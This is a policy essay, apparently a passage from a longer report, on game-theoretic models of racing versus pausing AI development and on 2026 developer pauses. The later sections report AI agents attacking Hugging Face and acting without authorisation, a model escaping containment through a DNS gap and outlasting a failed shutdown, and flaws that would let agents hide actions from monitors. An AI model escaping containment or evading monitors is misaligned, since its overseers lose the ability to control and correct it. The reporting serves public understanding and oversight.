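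Starting early makes the most sense for measures that take a long time to prepare, such as inspections and security. Governments can begin those now and still save most of the delay for later. An immediate halt makes more sense if, as Lifland thinks, the research needs many years, because waiting for better models would then save little of that time. If AI is expected to do nearly all the research within a year or two, there is more reason to wait, provided that officials can tell when to stop and still have the power to do it.

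## When rivals have reason to race and when to stop

Even officials who know exactly when AI development should stop may let it continue, because how much a country gains from pausing depends on whether its rivals pause too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither defect. In that situation, a promise to pause means little unless someone can punish the side that breaks it.

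That description fits only if the risk of catastrophe is fairly low. At higher risks the race becomes an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and otherwise prefers to race. Two countries in an assurance game can keep up a pause without punishing anyone, as long as each believes the other has stopped.

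### One table, three games

Suppose that two countries could build superintelligence, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. With invented figures, a country that wins alone gets 100 points and the loser gets 20. If both pause, or both race and finish together, each gets 60. A catastrophe leaves both with 0. Let *q* be the risk of catastrophe if one country races and *p* the risk if both do. On average, a country can expect:

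| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 60 | 20 × (1 − *q*) |
| **Race** | 100 × (1 − *q*) | 60 × (1 − *p*) |

The best choice depends on the two risks:

| Risk if one races, if both race | Both pause | Race against a pauser | Both race | Pause against a racer | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30% | 60 | 80 | 42 | 16 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 50%, 60% | 60 | 50 | 24 | 10 | assurance game |
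| 50%, 90% | 60 | 50 | 6 | 10 | pausing is always better |

With risks of 20% and 30%, a country scores higher by racing whether its rival pauses (80 points instead of 60) or races (42 instead of 16). Both countries therefore race and get 42 points each, although they would have got 60 each if both had paused.

If the risk of catastrophe is 50% when one country races and 60% when both do, each country does better to match its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. If the risk when both race rises to 90%, a country should pause even while its rival races, because joining in would raise the risk from 50% to 90%.

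In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Amodei agreed, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Their answers fit both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, since in either game both sides prefer a shared pause to a shared race. To tell the two games apart, the interviewer could have asked what each man would do if his rivals had already stopped and could not start again.

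### How high the risk has to be

In the worked example, racing against a rival that pauses is no longer worthwhile once *q* passes 40%. Winning alone is worth 40 points more than a shared pause, and a catastrophe is worth 60 points less. The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, or 40/(40 + 60).

The line therefore depends on how bad people think a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe counted as −300 points instead of 0, the loss would be 360 points, nine times the gain, and the line would fall to 10%. An August 2026 post on LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives the same rule and treats nine as a conservative ratio. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the line would fall to 1%. A government could therefore have reason to keep a mutual pause even if it believed that superintelligence would probably turn out well.

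The fear of losing does not affect this line, because a country can lose only if its rival races. It does affect how much trust a pause needs. With risks of 50% and 60%, let *t* be the chance that the rival really pauses. Pausing is better if

60*t* + 10(1 − *t*) > 50*t* + 24(1 − *t*),

which means that *t* must be above about 58%. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe, the country would need to be 71% sure. If the two risks were instead 60% and 70%, it would need to be only 33% sure, because a race would be so dangerous.

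Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this point to argue that the means of checking on a rival need not be perfect. Under the payoffs in their illustration, a country should cooperate if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will. They also argue that the dangers of superintelligence grow with the strategic advantage it offers. A superintelligence that could defeat any army would give rivals a reason to attack the data centres before anyone finished it. The same power would make it dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and would let whoever did control it overpower their own government.

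They still accept that a country, like the careful company in the introduction, may rationally build something it fears. In their example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. The leaders consider these outcomes equally bad, so they build. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5% would reverse their decision.

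### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about a race that has already started. If the rival will race regardless and a second racer adds nothing to the risk, so that *p* equals *q*, joining the race gives 60 × (1 − *q*) points and staying out gives 20 × (1 − *q*). Joining is three times as good at every level of risk short of certainty, because both payoffs are multiplied by the same chance of survival, 1 − *q*.

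Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". It can lead rational rivals to deploy AI they expect to do more harm than good, under conditions Tan calls the "suicide region". Smaller disasters would not slow them down, since being first would be as valuable as before. Tan's remedies are to hold developers liable for the harm they cause and to make the winner share the prize.

The reasoning is sound for a country that can neither influence its rival nor make the danger worse, but those are strong assumptions. Two developers in a hurry are probably more dangerous than one, and in the worked example a high enough *p* makes it better to stay out of the race. Tan also treats the rival's acceleration as given, so the model leaves out the possibility that one country might stop because the other paused.

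### Racing to the precipice

A developer that races rather than pauses must also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models that choice. In the model, *n* teams compete, and one of them always builds the AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

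A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *x* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

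*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety. A higher *µ* leads to more, because talent then matters more than cutting corners.

The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, the difference between the best and worst possible team is worth as much as dropping every precaution, and the formulas give these risks of disaster:

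| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other conditions. In the table, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer knowing everyone's. If *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1, the risk is 42% when they know everyone's capability and 33% when they know only their own.

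Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Frontier developers publish test scores within weeks of each other, so their situation is closer to the right-hand column than to one in which developers know nothing about each other's progress. This is a reason to be cautious about rules that would make them reveal exactly how far they have got. It is not a reason to oppose inspections that confirm a rival has stopped, because a country can learn that without learning how capable the rival's best model is.

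The model also assumes that a team taking every precaution runs no risk. If Mowshowitz is right that careful work with present methods would still leave much of the danger, even friendly teams would face a substantial risk. Every race in the model ends with somebody building the AI, so Armstrong and colleagues cannot say when the teams would agree not to build it.

### When a moratorium serves both states

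*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and a moratorium. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if there is a catastrophe. *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 for none to 1 for winner-takes-all. *C* has no upper limit, so a catastrophe can be far worse than losing, unlike in the 2013 model.

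The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The paper bases the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The more capable state is more likely to win, but either state can improve its chances by racing while the other pauses. This advantage is largest when there is little uncertainty (*σ*) about what building superintelligence takes.

A state prefers to join a moratorium that its rival is keeping if

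*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × *R* − 1.

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), *B* is the advantage from racing, equal to (1 − *s*)/*σ*, and *R* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state prefers to pause even though its rival is racing if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × [exp(*B*) − 1] × *R* − 1.

For two equally capable states, *R* is one half, and the formulas give these minimum values of *C*:

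| Conditions | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, little uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Under the conditions in the top row, both states race if they consider a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a moratorium easier to keep.

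Unequal states can make different choices. Suppose that the winner takes all, *σ* is 0.1, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if the laggard races, and the laggard races because this is its best chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". The leader's pause would then achieve little unless the leader could offer the laggard something for stopping, such as a share of the benefits.

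A more dangerous race does not always make a state more willing to stop alone. If racing carries a 30% risk instead of 15%, equal states in the top row join a mutual pause once *C* reaches 0.6, but they pause against a racing rival only if *C* exceeds 21. States in this model take risks to go faster, so a rival that takes more risk is also harder to beat. Between the two thresholds, whether states pause depends on trust, and this range is much wider than it is at 15% risk.

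For anyone who thinks losing control of a superintelligence would mean extinction, a *C* of 1.6 is a low threshold. But the calculation assumes that a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe. In the worked example with risks of 50% and 60%, if superintelligence built after a shared pause still carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, the pause would be worth 48 points instead of 60. That is less than the 50 points a country gets from racing alone, so the countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. How willing rivals are to stop therefore depends partly on how much safety research can achieve during a pause.

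The paper's "moratorium" is also milder than the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence. When both states pause, one still eventually builds superintelligence and gets the winner's advantage. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the institute behind the Statement.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments now consider a loss of control worse than they once did. They cite the open letters of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that year, and the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. These are signs of growing concern, but they do not show that any government considers a catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Much of the evidence is about how likely people think a disaster is, which the model holds fixed, rather than how bad they think it would be.

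### When rivals disagree about the risk

In the models so far, both sides see the same danger. Suppose instead that one country believes the risks are 20% and 30%, while the other believes they are 50% and 60%. The optimistic country races whatever happens. The worried country would have kept a mutual pause, but it expects its rival to race, so the optimistic country's choice leads both to race.

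If the worried country thinks that two racers would bring a 90% risk, it pauses anyway and the optimistic country races alone, which is what opponents of a slowdown fear. To prevent this, the optimistic country has to change its mind and the worried country has to know that it has, since making the worried country more worried doesn't help.

Two countries can race even when both believe the risk is high, if each thinks the other believes it is low. A joint assessment that both governments publicly accept would therefore help more than two secret assessments with the same conclusion. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly conclude that cooperation needs common knowledge of the danger. Rivals thus benefit more from sharing evidence about how their models misbehave than evidence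 about how capable those models are.

### When there is no single winner

The worked example gives the winner five times as many points as the loser. Lawfare describes the contest between the United States and China as having "no clear end state, no finish line", because digital technology is relatively easy to copy. If that is right, the two scores should be closer.

Suppose that the sole winner gets 70 points and the loser 50, with a risk of 20% if one country races and 30% if both do. Racing while the rival pauses now gives 56 points, less than the 60 from a shared pause. If the rival races, racing gives 42 and pausing gives 40. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, and a country needs to be only about 33% sure that its rival will pause for pausing to be the better choice. Tan's proposal that the winner share its gains would have the same effect by agreement, though a country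 that had just won a decisive advantage might not keep its word.

A laggard may even benefit from waiting. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too early, but also that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Learning this way is possible only if the first failure is survivable, so this incentive could slow the release of a new kind of medical AI but would not protect against a superintelligence that kills everyone.

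The best argument that the race is winner-takes-all is that automated AI research would turn a small lead into a permanent one. But people who expect this also have the most reason to expect developers to lose control of their AI.

### When there are more than two developers

A country may need more confidence in each rival when it has several. With one rival and risks of 50% and 60%, it needed to be 58% sure that the rival would pause. Suppose instead that it has five rivals, any one of which could spoil the pause by racing. If their choices are independent, the country must be about 90% sure of each, because the chance that all five pause is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

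Firms also take less care when they have more competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect to be worse off on average if they succeed. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains this with much the same logic as Tan's: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

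Giving each firm more resources makes the outcome safer when there are fewer firms than that critical number, and more dangerous when there are more. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire if only a few developers remained, because they might cut back on safety. Mergers reduce the number of competitors, but they leave fewer people in control of a very powerful technology.

The same work offers some support for Amodei's "race to the top". If one firm can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, because they have less need to hurry to keep up. The firm must not be able to quietly abandon the commitment, and that is harder to arrange than an announcement.

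### When rivals can watch and respond

Countries and companies can slow down for a month, see what their rivals do, and speed up again. Abraham and colleagues study a version of the race in which two countries choose between careful and accelerated development every round, until one builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most work that requires human thought.

Suppose that a country which accelerates while the other is careful gains 16 points on average if AGI arrives in that round, and that both countries lose 10 points if AGI is built in a hurry. If they could choose only once, both would accelerate, because 16 is more than 10. Now suppose that they agree to be careful, and that if either cheats, both accelerate permanently. A country that cheats gains the 16 points only if AGI arrives before the other reacts, but it loses the 10 points no matter when AGI arrives. If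 other profits are the same throughout, both stay careful as long as the chance of AGI in any one round is below 10/16, or 62.5%.

A round here is the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. Quick detection makes cooperation easier, while an expected breakthrough makes it harder, because a country might gain from cheating before anyone can react. An agreement that works well for years could fail in the last few months, when it matters most. The threat of a permanent race is also a weaker deterrent if both countries earn less from AI along the way when both are careful than when both hurry.

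Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the fastest possible speed of AI development, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm is ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. The outcome depends on the hazard, which is roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time once the firms have raced ahead of safety:

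- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot keep up a permanent slowdown.
- If it is between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, either racing or pacing can last.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last, but unconditional racing cannot.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety research advancing half as fast as AI can, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances nine-tenths as fast, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes firms more willing to hold back because they give up less growth by staying within safe limits. Between the cut-offs, however, it does not by itself end a race.

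Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If firms can hide new models before release, one of them can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing may then last only if the delay before release is short enough. This is consistent with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because teams in that model could not respond to what they learned by punishing a cheat or rewarding restraint. They could use the information only to judge when cutting corners would benefit them.

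Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, assumes that stopping is permanent, as it might be for a company that dismissed its researchers. Each firm then wants its rival to stop first. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because whoever stops first loses ground until the other finds out. If news travels fast enough, both eventually stop, though they may go somewhat too far while each waits for the other. Agreeing on a date to stop would avoid some of that delay.

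The paper also models firms that suspect their rival is irrational and will never stop. Both firms race to disaster if they have little trust in each other's rationality. They may stop at once or race forever if they have a moderate amount, and they are very likely to stop if they have a lot. A company whose leaders describe superintelligence as inevitable may therefore make its rivals less willing to pause, even if it would stop when they did.

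### When leaders want something different

The people who decide for a country may value the outcomes differently from its public. At a 50% risk, racing against a rival that pauses was worth 50 points to the country as a whole. Suppose the country's leader values winning at 150 points, because control of a superintelligence would bring enormous power at home. Racing is then worth 75 points to the leader, more than the 60 from a shared pause. The leader would therefore race even if the rival had verifiably stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma, although the public's payoffs are those of an assurance game.

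A leader's age could have a similar effect. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that building superintelligence quickly might decide whether a leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The author doubted that most government officials think this way yet, but said the heads of AI companies might. Bostrom's calculations show how strong that motive could be for someone who gives little weight to future generations.

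Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces a domestic contest every four years as well as the international one. A president who expects voters to punish any sign of falling behind China has a reason to race, while one who faces a frightened public has a reason to stop. In both cases, rivals have to judge whether the next president will feel the same, so they will trust a pause less if it depends on one leader's views than if it is written into law.

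Even leaders who faithfully represented their own citizens would take too much risk from the world's point of view, because each would count only the deaths in their own country. In Tan's two-player model, the total harm from a catastrophe is therefore twice what either player counts. The gap is larger in reality, since most people live in countries outside the race and would die in the same catastrophe without having had any chance of winning.

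## What happened when companies slowed in 2026

Between June and December 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training twice, Anthropic postponed a large training run, and the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days. Rivals were free to continue each time, so these episodes are a rough test of whether one developer can slow down under competition. The test is mild because neither company stopped its research entirely.

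### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in the summer, its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and the possible hacking ability of Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

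Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. Right after the July attack, the company had stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then resumed this work gradually. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold with no restart date. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

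OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored.

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, 24 days after it announced the pause (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The launch was not necessarily reckless, since OpenAI had used the time to build better monitoring and containment. But because the product was on sale within a month, the pause is weak evidence about whether a company would give up a product for safety.

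### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. It used the gap to ask an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

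OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It abandoned the training run of the model that had got out and planned a new one with better alignment training. The rest of the company kept working, and OpenAI held its annual developer conference on 29 September, during the pause.

Training resumed on 1 October, after eleven days. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, as well as a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

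Eleven days were therefore enough to repair specific security faults, but not to show that none remained. In October METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

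### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's slowdown had no such trigger. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

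The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building stronger models to alignment, security and monitoring, on top of dozens it had moved earlier. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited internal use of one model until it had done more testing. Customers kept access to every model they already had. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

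Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake delay. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle this by checking whether the company had scheduled the run for November and what it used the chips for instead.

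Anthropic's 14-day wait, the short version of Amodei's proposed waiting period, is a separate measure. It applies after the company trains each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The wait rules out only research into making future models more capable, so Anthropic may use the new model for alignment research immediately.

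### The models Anthropic had to withdraw in June

The US government had already shown that it could impose an interruption. On 12 June, ten days after Trump set up the voluntary review of frontier models, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which limit the technology that may go to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Around the same time, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

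The order applied to finished models, so it is evidence about stopping sales rather than training. No figure for the lost revenue is public, but Anthropic sold shares for $81 billion five months later, so losing its best products for 19 days did the company no obvious lasting harm. The episode also shows that officials can act within days when they want to, though they did so with little of the defined procedure that Amodei now asks for.

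### Why six weeks may gain only two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate comes from the group's forecasting model, which simulates how better AI speeds up research that in turn produces better AI. The group uses the model to estimate when AI will reach milestones such as matching the best human researchers at AI research.

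The figure is small mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. During the six weeks, its staff can keep finding better training methods with the help of existing models, and the run can use those methods when it starts. The company loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers had it arrived on time.

Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster (an invented figure). If it arrives 42 days late, researchers spend those 42 days doing work that would have taken just under 40 days with the new model, so they lose about two and a half days. As with the waiting period, the loss would be much larger once AI was doing most of the research.

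The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the forecast because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Häggström still finds the offer hopelessly small. He supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point where AI reaches a critical level. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait.

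Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", which is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days. He is comparing the delay with the gap between competitors, and a customer who wants the best model may notice that Anthropic's next one is a month late. The AI Futures Project is estimating how much the delay postpones dangerous AI, which may be several models away. A delay can therefore weaken a company's position in the market considerably while gaining the world very little time. Stopping the research itself would gain more time than postponing one run.

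### How the delays compare with the leads

Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The table compares each interruption with a lead of three months over an American rival and six months over a Chinese one.

| Interruption | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
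|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models withdrawn, June | 19 days | 21% | 10% |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning pause, summer | 14 days | 15% | 8% |
| OpenAI's pause, September | 11 days | 12% | 6% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | at least 42 days | 46% | 23% |

These percentages overstate how far each interruption set a company back, because its other work continued. Even if they were accurate, no single interruption would let a rival three months behind catch up, though three delays like Anthropic's would, unless the rival also slowed. A company in front can evidently take one or two short pauses without losing its lead, but the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September is several times longer than its lead over other American developers.

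### Whether rivals slowed too

The public record of releases from August to early December shows no general slowdown:

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| By 11 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| October | Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), for selected users |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) |
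| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) |

The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). That period began at about the time OpenAI ended its September pause. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

Release dates are an imperfect test of whether a company slowed down, because companies finish most of a model's training well before they release it. A rival that cut back training in September might still have released models all autumn. It is also too early to see any response to Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced only on 30 November. Still, Hassabis had called the direction of Amodei's September essay correct, and Google's releases afterwards show no sign of a slowdown.

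One LessWrong commenter thought that safety problems had delayed OpenAI in the autumn by about as much time as Anthropic was now giving up. If so, Anthropic's delay may not change which company is ahead. But that would be luck, since OpenAI's delay came from a security failure rather than a deal with Anthropic.

None of these pauses was designed to find out whether rivals would follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a pause that would test this. He is answering a post by Scott Alexander that argued against a company stopping alone. Under Irving's plan, a frontier developer would announce that it had stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research too. It would move the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if nobody else paused.

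Irving argues that such a pause is in one way easier than a conditional commitment. A company can define its own pause to fit its existing teams, whereas a promise to stop once others have stopped requires it to act on ambiguous evidence about what they are doing. Under his plan, the company would still face this difficulty when deciding whether to conclude that its rivals won't follow. It could reduce the problem by setting a date in advance. Anthropic has done part of what he suggests by moving staff, but it has not stopped capabilities research or asked rivals to match its delay by a certain date.

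### Customers, investors, chips and staff

Rojas points out that Anthropic depends heavily on business customers. These customers plan their products around new models, and if Anthropic's next model is late, they can switch to OpenAI or Google. A delay of a few weeks is unlikely to make many of them rewrite their software to switch, but a delay of a year might.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. They had begun trading on 19 November, after the largest initial share sale on record. One day's rise does not prove that investors liked the delay, because other news can move a share price, but it is evidence against the idea that a company's share price will automatically fall if it slows down. The sale is little evidence of how investors view a slowdown, since it took place eleven days before the announcement. Investors may react differently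 if a pause starts to reduce revenue. OpenAI faces less of this pressure from investors for now, because Altman ruled out a share sale in 2026.

Computing power is another source of pressure, because developers commit to much of it years ahead and have to pay for it whether they train or not. If a company paid $1 billion a month for chips (an invented figure) and left a fifth of them idle for six weeks, it would waste about $280 million. But a company short of chips can use those it frees from training to serve paying customers. Siddiqui reports that Astra was so popular in September that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A brief pause may cost a company in that position little, although a long one would leave it selling an ageing model.

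Staff can push a company to keep going or to slow down. People who joined to build the strongest models may leave if the company stops building them. But in the weeks before OpenAI's September pause, the most visible pressure came from people who wanted more caution. Employees had resigned, and warnings from former researchers had spread widely. Altman told staff at a company meeting that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. OpenAI was also dealing with the consequences of its agents' behaviour, including a Senate investigation. By late October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

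The commercial pressure was therefore real in 2026, but it did not stop companies from pausing for a few weeks. No company has yet tested whether it could survive a pause long enough for a competitor to take its customers.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided independently to slow down. If they had agreed with each other to do so, they might have broken American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, such as a promise among oil companies to pump less so that prices rise. An agreement among AI developers to hold back better models looks similar, because customers would get those models later than they would under competition.

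Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, holding that a defendant cannot justify such an agreement on the grounds that competition itself is harmful. Developers who said that competition was making AI dangerous would be making much the same argument. They would have a better chance with a narrow agreement on safety standards, because courts usually judge those by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

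Even a public offer to competitors can create antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because it had used a call with investors to tell its main rival the terms on which it would end a price war. A promise to slow down if others do is about safety rather than prices, but it is similar enough to concern a cautious lawyer.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers need evidence of an agreement, because companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. They must also show that the agreement harmed them,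 which will be hard after an autumn of frequent releases. But a successful private plaintiff can recover three times the damage, so even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage talks.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for one. He is right about anything a company can do alone, including both of OpenAI's pauses, and probably right about sharing research on how models misbehave. His argument is weaker if he wants the coordinated pause he raised with his staff.

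OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed shared limits on how capable models can be. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a simple limit on how well models predict text would help, but that developers could cheat. For example, a company could train a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". It would do worse at predicting ordinary text, so its score could stay within the limit. To catch such tricks, rivals would have to examine one another's training in detail, and antitrust lawyers usually warn competitors against exchanging that kind of information. An independent inspector could check the training without passing the details on.

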